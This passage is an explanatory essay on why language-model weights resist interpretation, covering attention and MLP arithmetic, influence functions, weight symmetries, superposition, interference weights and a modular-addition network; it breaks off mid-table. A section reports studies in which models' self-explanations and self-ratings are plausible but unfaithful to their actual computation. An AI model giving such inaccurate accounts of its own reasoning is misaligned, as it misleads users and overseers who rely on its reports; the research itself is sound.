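# Why the weights of large language models resist explanation, and what explaining a prediction could mean

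## Weights, activations and the meanings of "explaining a prediction"

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece from the text so far, software picks one piece and appends it, and the computation runs again. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, but an automatic training process on a very large body of text sets the billions of numbers it uses, and nobody assigns any of them a meaning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) calls this training process "much simpler and less interpretable" than the techniques that engineers build around it.

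Interpretability researchers therefore start with the finished numbers and the model's behaviour, and try to work out how the numbers produce the behaviour. An ordinary user can more simply ask the model why it gave an answer. The model generates its reply through the same next-piece computation as everything else it writes, so the reply may or may not describe what produced the answer.

### From text to a prediction

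*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies a prompt that is a useful running example: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completes it with "Austin".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. An embedding matrix supplies a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each text position to which every layer adds its output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling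 steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each of its heads multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how much the first position should draw on the second. The head turns these scores into proportions that add up to 1, mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream. In the Dallas prompt, information about "Dallas" can reach the last position, where the model makes its prediction, only through attention.

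The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron (in the original transformer, one that replaces negative values with zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose there were only three candidates, with a logit of 2 for "Austin", 1 for "Houston" and 0 for "Dallas". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The probabilities are therefore 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

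The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, also called parameters. After training, they stay the same for every input. Queries, neuron values, the residual stream and the logits are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. The proportions inside an attention head are also activations, although the literature calls them "attention weights". A weight's contribution to an answer depends on the activation it multiplies, which is one reason a weight is so hard to interpret on its own. Another reason is superposition, in which a model stores more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions.

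A third difficulty is the number of weights. The smaller of the two open models in OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion weights in 24 layers and uses about 3.6 billion of them to process each token. The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion weights. Looking at one weight per second would take about 660 years for the smaller model and nearly 89,000 years for the larger one.

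### Loss, KL divergence and ablation

Researchers who alter a model need to measure how much its predictions changed, and two measures do most of this work.

Cross-entropy loss compares the prediction with the token that came next. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. In the three-word example, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41 nats, if the text continues with "Austin", and about 2.41 nats if it continues with "Dallas". Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training text. Developers also use this measure, often called log-perplexity, to track progress from model to model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's models improved on a fixed set of unseen code by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. These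 measurements don't show how the models make their predictions.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two predictions with each other and ignores what the text really said. For each token it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the first probability and the second, weights it by the first probability, and adds up the results:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions agree exactly. Suppose an altered model still gives "Austin" 0.665 but swaps the other two probabilities, so that "Houston" gets 0.090 and "Dallas" 0.245. The loss on "Austin" is unchanged, but the KL divergence from the original prediction to the altered one is 0.245 − 0.090, or about 0.15 nats, because the logarithms of the three probability ratios are about 0, 1 and −1. A change to the model can therefore alter its prediction without affecting the loss.

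The most common alteration is ablation, in which an experimenter removes a part of the model, or sets its output to zero or an average value, and measures how much worse the model performs. A large drop in performance shows that the rest of the model depended on the part, but not what the part computed. A small drop is harder to interpret because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Barez and colleagues list this "hydra effect" among the reasons finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

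### Five things to want from "why did it say Austin?"

Someone who asks this question may want to know which parts of the prompt mattered. Input-attribution methods give each token a score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, score a token's effect on an internal unit by multiplying the token's vector by the gradient of the unit's activation, which is roughly how fast the activation changes as the vector changes. The natural way to check such scores is erasure, since deleting the top-scoring tokens should change the answer if the scores are right, and deleting the lowest-scoring ones should not. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that heat-maps of this kind assume that each part of the input contributes independently. That assumption fits the Dallas prompt poorly, because "capital" and "Dallas" lead to "Austin" only in combination.

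Explaining a prediction can also mean identifying what would have changed it. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, for example, changes the answer to "Sacramento". Anyone who can run the model can try such substitutions without looking inside it. They show what the answer depends on but not how the model reached it, because a model that had memorised a list of cities with their state capitals would give the same answers as one that first worked out the state.

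Telling those two models apart requires knowing their internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of more readable units and traced which units drove which. They found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" together with "capital" to "Austin". They then tested this path in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" units, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" units and switched on the "California" units from the Oakland prompt, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step. But the two-step path does not fully explain even this prompt, because the team also found a "shortcut" path running alongside it. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two-step path does not seem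 limited to one model, since Arora and colleagues describe very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their automated pipeline produced groups of neurons with labels such as "Texas" and "say Austin".

Explaining a prediction can also mean giving the reason that justifies the answer, which here is that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. These facts about geography support "Austin" just as well if the model guessed. If the model had answered "Houston", there would be no good justification, but there would still be parts of the prompt that mattered, internal steps, and changes that would have produced another answer.

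Finally, a person asking for an explanation of the error might want to know which training documents led the model to make it.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

The simplest method is to search the training data for text the model may have copied. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the longest stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training corpus. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a short biography of Celine Dion, in which the tool matches fragments such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A match of that length makes copying likely. But Barez and colleagues note that matches do not explain how a model combined its sources, which is what matters in translation, poetry or reasoning. The search is nearly useless for a one-word answer like "Austin", because the word must occur in a huge number of documents.

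Influence functions rest on another idea, that a document mattered to an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Testing this directly would mean deleting the document, retraining the model and comparing the answers, once for every document in the corpus, which requires too much compute for a large model. Influence functions instead use the finished model to estimate the effect of retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace the method to robust statistics in the 1970s and to Koh and Liang, who adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

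The derivation starts from weights that minimise the average training loss. At a minimum the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, is zero. Now give one document z slightly more importance by adding ε times its loss to the total. The minimum shifts a little, and at the new minimum the gradient of the new total must again be zero. Solving for the shift gives

change in weights per unit of ε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

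where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document. H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the training loss, so it describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights leave the minimum, or how firmly the rest of the corpus holds them in place. To get the effect on a particular answer, one multiplies by the gradient of the loss on that answer:

influence = −∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If a model had a single weight, with a gradient of −0.5 for the answer, a gradient of −0.6 for the document and a curvature of 2, the influence would be −0.15. Raising the document's importance by 0.01 would then lower the loss on the answer by about 0.0015 nats. The document counts as helpful because the two gradients have the same sign, so adjusting the weight to make the document easier to predict also makes the answer easier to predict.

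For a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, the Hessian would have more than 10²⁰ entries, so practical methods approximate it. One of the best known, K-FAC, treats the layers separately and replaces each layer's share of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2 million stored numbers instead of a trillion.

The assumptions are a bigger problem than the size. Developers rarely train a language model all the way to a minimum, and the true Hessian often has no usable inverse. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the standard fixes change the quantity being estimated. The modified formula approximates the effect of nudging the finished model towards the document while holding its other predictions and its weights close to where they are, which differs from the effect of retraining without the document. Even exact leave-one-out scores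 might miss the influence of documents that matter as a group. If thousands of pages state that Austin is the capital of Texas, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero even though the model learned the fact from them collectively. Sindlinger and colleagues mention this problem among the theoretical objections, along with the sensitivity of the result to chance differences between training runs.

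Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the right documents in practice, using cases where they had good reason to think they knew the right documents beforehand. They removed from a corpus the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, and kept the cases that only the first model got right. Then they checked which sentences the influence scores ranked highest. The models were small, GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

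Results for grammar varied widely. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern itself. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the largest model reached at most 30%, though many of the other top-ranked sentences were somewhat related to the pattern, as "the boy hurt his knee" is.

Results were worse for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. At most 35% of the top ten sentences from one corpus, and at most 26% from Wikipedia, mentioned both the city and the country. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the team attributes to a normalisation step that inflates the scores of very short sentences.

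The method did not necessarily miss the real causes. The Wikipedia model got 20.5% of the facts that its corpus supported, and removing the relevant sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points, so much of its success must have come from something else, perhaps how often a city's name appears. The scoring was also strict, because only sentences with both names counted as hits, although the filter had also removed single mentions of rarer names. Still, a user who wanted the source for a fact would mostly get sentences that do not state it. Results for larger models are not clearly better. In work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, which Sindlinger and colleagues cite, supporting documents appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

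Influence scores may still be useful when few high-scoring documents state the relevant fact, because a document can teach a skill without sharing any content with the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of an English-to-Chinese translation of a passage about playing frisbee with a dog. The influential training text was a celebrity profile in English with Chinese after each sentence, which a search for copied text would have missed. Retraining offers some support too. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues deleted highly ranked sentences that did not contain the grammatical pattern under study, and accuracy fell further than after random deletions. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. There are few such checks,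 partly because they take a lot of compute. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take the reverse approach. They adjust the model slightly to make its own output more or less likely, then see which training texts become easier or harder to predict. They report better results than earlier methods but still call identifying the most influential data a "fundamental open problem". Having several methods to choose from is a risk when money or blame depends on the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. All these methods also need the training corpus, which a company can withhold even if it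 publishes the model's weights.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

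Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot test faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

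They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This seems right for the Dallas prompt, where the two-step account has experimental support but is incomplete.

The distinction matters most for explanations that models write themselves. A self-explanation is text in which a model gives a reason for its output or describes its own state. Barez and colleagues note that training rewards fluent and knowledgeable text, which need not report internal computation accurately. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 an impossible task and required them to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One available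 tool was described as relieving strain but had no effect on the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. Szeider allows that the description's wording may have shifted some internal state that the ratings tracked, but either way the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going.

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer, so it can influence the answer, although the model may also get there by a route that the text leaves out. An explanation written after the answer had no part in producing it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" and then wrote that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would match the two-step path that Lindsey and colleagues found but omit the shortcut. A model that had only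 memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin could well write the same explanation, and a reader would find it just as convincing.

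## A one-layer model in which a large weight can mean nothing

Anyone who distrusts what a model writes about itself could look at its weights instead. A correct reading of them would hold for every prompt, whereas the two-step path behind "Austin" was found for only one. But the weights are hard to interpret because linear algebra allows many quite different sets of weights to define the same model, and superposition is an even harder problem to get around.

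### The same model in different numbers

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a matrix A and then multiplies the result by a matrix B. Pick any invertible matrix M, and replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The output stays the same, because M⁻¹ and M cancel:

(BM⁻¹)(MA) = BA

For example, let M have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so that M⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

| Version | A | B | BA |
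|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (5, 5), (10, 5) |
| Rewritten | (5, 5), (4, 3) | (1, 0), (−2, 5) | (5, 5), (10, 5) |

All eight entries of A and B have changed. One entry of B is now 0, which looks like a missing connection, and another has changed sign. Yet both versions give the same output for every input. For example, both turn (1, 1) into (10, 15). Nothing about the model's behaviour makes one version the right one to read.

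Transformers have a lot of this freedom. In an attention head, only the mixing across positions comes between the value matrix and the output matrix. This mixing does not interfere with M, so one matrix can be multiplied by M and the other by M⁻¹ without changing the result. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) therefore study the product of the two matrices, and likewise the product of the query and key matrices. They also point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in the attention layers of a model with 110 million weights. That is only about 1% of the total, but enough to change practically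 every entry in the attention matrices.

Some architectures restrict the choice of M. Many recent models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its query and key by an angle that depends on the position. M then has to be compatible with these rotations, so it can do little more than rotate and rescale each pair. This restriction doesn't apply to the value and output matrices.

In the MLP, the nonlinear function removes most of this freedom to rewrite the weights. Suppose that, in the example above, a function between A and B replaces negative values with zero. If A produces (1, −1), the function turns this into (1, 0) and B gives (2, 1). In the rewritten version, MA produces (1, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and BM⁻¹ gives (1, −2), so the outputs no longer agree. With this function, one can still reorder the neurons or rescale each by a positive number, but not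 blend them. An individual neuron is therefore more natural to examine than an individual entry of the residual stream.

The remaining freedom is useful in practice because rounding weights to four bits does less damage in some versions of a model than in others. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) trained rotations to find a version of Llama 2 7B that rounding damages less. On a short test text, this cut the rounded model's loss from about 2.41 to 1.70 nats and barely changed the unrounded model's loss.

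Rescaling can also mislead people who measure importance from the weights. Doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves every prediction the same, but halves the gradient for the query matrix and doubles the gradient for the key matrix. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves that such rescalings can put a model's heads in any order of measured importance. In one test, Kim took two versions of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and removed the 22 heads with the lowest gradient scores from each. The two lists differed in four heads. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests. Gradients with respect to the input tokens, which many input-attribution methods use, don't have this problem because they depend only on the function the model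 computes.

Multiplying the matrices together solves the problem for weights too, as long as both ends of the product have a fixed meaning. In the product that links input tokens to output tokens, for instance, every M cancels with its M⁻¹. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the numbers in such a product virtual weights. A virtual weight gives the direct effect of one part of the model on another, however many matrices lie between them.

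### Three features in two dimensions

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a model represents a feature as a direction. A layer adds a vector in that direction when the feature is present, and a later layer detects the feature by taking a dot product with the same direction. This works perfectly when the directions for different features are at right angles, but a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

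Suppose a model has to store three equally important features in two dimensions. The best arrangement spaces them 120° apart, for example as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, its dot products with the three vectors give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the first feature also affects the readings for the other two. Replacing negative values with zero removes these false readings. But if the first two features are present together, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.866) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model detects both features at half their true strength.

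This trade-off is worthwhile when features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the networks stored only the two most important. When the features were rare, the networks stored more than two, with some overlap. Networks without the nonlinear function never stored more than two.

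Superposition could also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues write that neurons with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. An MLP's neurons don't necessarily each mean something, even if they are natural things to examine.

The overlap between features also affects the weights. In the example with three features, the virtual weight from each feature to its own reading is 1, and the six weights between different features are all −0.5. If the network's job is to pass each feature on unchanged, these six weights do not help. They exist only because three directions cannot be further apart in a plane, and they would vanish if the model had a third dimension. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them interference weights. When they trained the same kind of small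 network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In a more realistic network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not leave only the useful ones. They could tell the two apart because they had designed the task and knew which connections it required. Nobody knows this for a language model, so the test has to be how a weight affects the model's predictions.

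### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied this test to a language model small enough for measurements that take a great deal of computation. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream is 256 numbers wide, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it has about 2.9 million weights in total. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and left out the normalisation steps that most transformers contain so that each path between two units is a fixed product of matrices.

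The shortest path leads from the current token straight to the output. The embedding matrix holds 256 numbers for the token "IN", and the final matrix holds 256 numbers for each possible next token, such as "E". The dot product of these two lists is the virtual weight from "IN" to "E", the amount that "IN" adds to the logit for "E" whenever "IN" is the current token, whatever came before. The 4,096 tokens form nearly 17 million such pairs, and 4,096 directions cannot all be at right angles in 256 dimensions.

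The MLP needs an extra step because its neurons are polysemantic. Dictionary learning methods try to address this by describing an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a wide network that learns to reproduce an activation vector while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. It describes what the vector contains but not how the MLP computed it, which is why Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, consider it a poor fit for tracing computations.

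A transcoder has the same wide and mostly inactive layer, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. One matrix leads into its features and another leads out, so matrix products connect each token to each feature and each feature to each possible next token. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the same substitution to trace effects without approximating the MLP's nonlinear function. The transcoder in Turner and colleagues' model has 4,096 features in place of the 1,024 neurons.

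The transcoder's predictions are not perfect. Turner and colleagues add the missing part back as a correction at every position, so the rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original, but their scores do not cover the correction. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that even when a transcoder closely matches a layer's output, it can do so by a different mechanism from the one the layer uses.

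With positions in the text counted as inputs alongside tokens, there are 5,120 possible inputs, and the virtual weights fall into six groups:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Next token | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position | Feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Next token | 16.8 million |
| Earlier or current token or position, through attention | Next token | 83.9 million |
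| Earlier or current token or position, through attention | Feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | 104.9 million |

The attention groups are so large because each of the four heads has its own set of virtual weights. The model has about 331 million virtual weights in total, over a hundred times as many as the original weights, because every pair of units has its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream. But each virtual weight connects two things that a person has some chance of recognising.

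### Why "IN" points to "utions"

The training text includes some academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After "IN" it predicts "E". Turner and colleagues split this prediction into the contributions of three paths. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, and "E" has the highest total when the scores are added.

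The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token leads to "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. Other paths push the logit for "utions" down so far that the model hardly ever gives it much probability, so training had little reason to remove the weight. A person reading only the weights might mistake this one for evidence that the model had learned an unusual word.

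Turner and colleagues use two measurements to find such cases. The effectiveness of a weight is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here a lists the amount that the weight adds to each logit, p lists the model's probabilities, and E is the average over a large body of text. Varₚ(a) is the variance of the amounts in a when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the amounts matter. F, the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, expresses the same variance in matrix form.

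For a weight w that affects only one logit, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source (1 when "IN" is the current token and 0 otherwise) and p is now the probability of the target token. Suppose one weight of 2 leads to a token with a probability of 0.00001, and another weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 0.2. Each time the source is active, the first contributes about 0.00002 nats and the second 0.08. The smaller weight is 4,000 times as effective, because it acts on a token that the model is seriously considering.

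The helpfulness of a weight is the average rise in the loss when the experimenters remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. For a weight that affects one logit, removing it at a position where the source has an activation of 1 changes the loss by

ln[1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)], plus w if the target token really does come next.

If a weight is 1 and the model gives its target a probability of 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.865 nats when the target comes next and lowers it by about 0.135 nats when something else does. If the target comes next a fifth of the time, removal raises the average loss by 0.065 nats, so the weight is helpful even though it makes four predictions out of five slightly worse. Turner and colleagues found that this mixture of gains and losses is typical, and it is also why measuring helpfulness takes so much text. They used a billion tokens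 for each weight they sampled at random, but estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights from about 537 million tokens.

The formula shows why the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only make predictions worse. The target never comes next in the training text, so the added w never applies, and the logarithm is negative for any positive weight. Removing the weight would very slightly improve every prediction it affects.

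Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size changes the list completely. "utions" is no longer near the top, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the leading tokens. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens are also upper-case continuations pronounceable after "IN". Sorting by helpfulness gives mostly the same top few tokens.

### When size is a good guide and when it isn't

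Large virtual weights can also be helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights lead to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the opening bytes of Chinese characters, which the tokenizer splits into several pieces. Its most negative weights lead to tokens such as " European" and " fran". These weights make sense for such a feature, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list.

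Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

A feature for line breaks in computer code shows another way that weights can mislead. It is active almost only on newline tokens, inside repeated declarations of the kind common in Java or C#. Its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from positions in the text, and the weight from the newline token itself is small. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and this contribution almost cancels the direct one, so the large position weights don't mean that the feature tracks position. When Turner and colleagues plotted the two contributions against each other, they got a line with a slope of −0.993.

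The most effective inputs were negative weights from whitespace tokens other than newlines. Through attention, the feature receives input indicating that the text is the right kind of code. This input is about as strong on other whitespace as on newlines, and the negative weights then keep the feature off for everything except newlines. The largest weights were misleading, and even the right weights could be understood only together with attention.

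Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly always helpful. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights spread over the full range of effectiveness. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and the least effective weights had almost no effect. Training apparently makes the influential weights helpful and leaves many of the others uncorrected, since correcting them would help little.

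### How much is left to read

If most virtual weights do nothing, we should be able to remove them and read the rest. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 45% had almost no effect, removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model has a loss of 3.38, so an increase of 0.07 reverses only about 1.4% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first, regardless of effectiveness, raised the loss far more.

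But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights. When the team kept only 1%, roughly the number in the original model, performance got much worse.

Selecting weights by helpfulness may not shorten the list much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. This overstates how many weights are useful, because most values are very close to zero and about half of any set of tiny random effects will be positive. But Turner and colleagues report that tens of percent remain even if one counts only weights whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero.

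An estimated 2.43% of the virtual weights (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) provide 99%. The 8 million figure comes from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, however, and removing millions together could have quite different effects. Even in this one-layer model, reading 45 million weights at one second each would take almost a year and a half.

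Turner and colleagues doubt that a better measure of importance would help much, because they think the problem is the choice of units. The same computation can be dense in one set of units, or basis, and sparse in another. Suppose 500 tokens can end a word, 1,000 can begin one, and each of the 500 raises the logit of each of the 1,000 by the same amount. Describing this in terms of tokens takes 500,000 weights. With one additional unit meaning "a word has just ended", it takes only 500 weights into the unit and 1,000 out of it.

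This diagnosis is plausible but so far unproven. Turner and colleagues did not find a basis in which their model becomes sparse, and their result is equally compatible with no such basis existing. Their transcoder could be improved, since some of its features are still polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are as well. Other groups try to learn better units from the weights themselves, as Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) do in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, or train models with most weights at zero from the start.

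### From one layer to many

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is strong evidence that interference occurs in trained language models. It connects two ordinary tokens, so a bad transcoder cannot have produced it. Every transformer also has the direct path this weight belongs to, although in most of them normalisation makes the path's effect vary more.

Larger models show signs of the same thing. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that predicts the name of a game, and many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. The list made more sense when they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features were active together. This correction takes little computation, but it has faults. It ranks some very small weights near the top just because their features often occur together. It also handles suppression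 badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off will seldom be active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how the odd weights affected the loss, so calling them interference is an inference from how they look.

The percentages from the one-layer model are unlikely to carry over to larger or longer-trained models. A wider residual stream has more room to keep features apart, but a larger model also has more features to store. The small model's loss was still falling when its training ended, and Olah and colleagues found that the pattern of interference in their toy networks changed as training continued.

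The measurements also scale poorly. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which makes about 900 trillion ordered pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that a full account of a large model may need billions of features. Testing each connection by removing it is infeasible at that size. Tracing one prompt at a time, as in the Dallas example, avoids much of the difficulty, because a virtual weight has no effect on a prompt where its source feature is inactive.

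Filtering also gives up part of the appeal of weights, because effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over a particular body of text, and a description filtered by them may not hold for every prompt. The weight to "utions" is negligible because other paths suppress that token on text like the training data, but they might not suppress it on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, a description that omits interference weights could be accurate for ordinary text but wrong for adversarial examples.

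## A network trained on modular addition, and the rival explanations of it

Researchers have had more success reading the weights of small networks that learn a single task. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The task has so few possible inputs that researchers can check a theory about the weights against the network's behavior on all of them.

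In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads, an MLP of 512 neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. It has about 230,000 weights in total, less than a tenth as many as Turner and colleagues' language model. It receives two numbers and an equals sign, and produces 113 logits, one for each possible sum. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on the rest climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

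### Adding with angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. First, the embedding matrix converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle. The angle w between one number and the next is k × 360°/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of the two inputs, a and b, into those of their sum:

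cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output matrices compare the result with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5. With a frequency of 1, the numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is 144° after a full turn. That is the angle for 2, the right answer. With a frequency of 2, the numbers are 144° apart, and the angles add up to 1,008°, or 288°, which is again the angle for 2. The scores for the five possible answers are:

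| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
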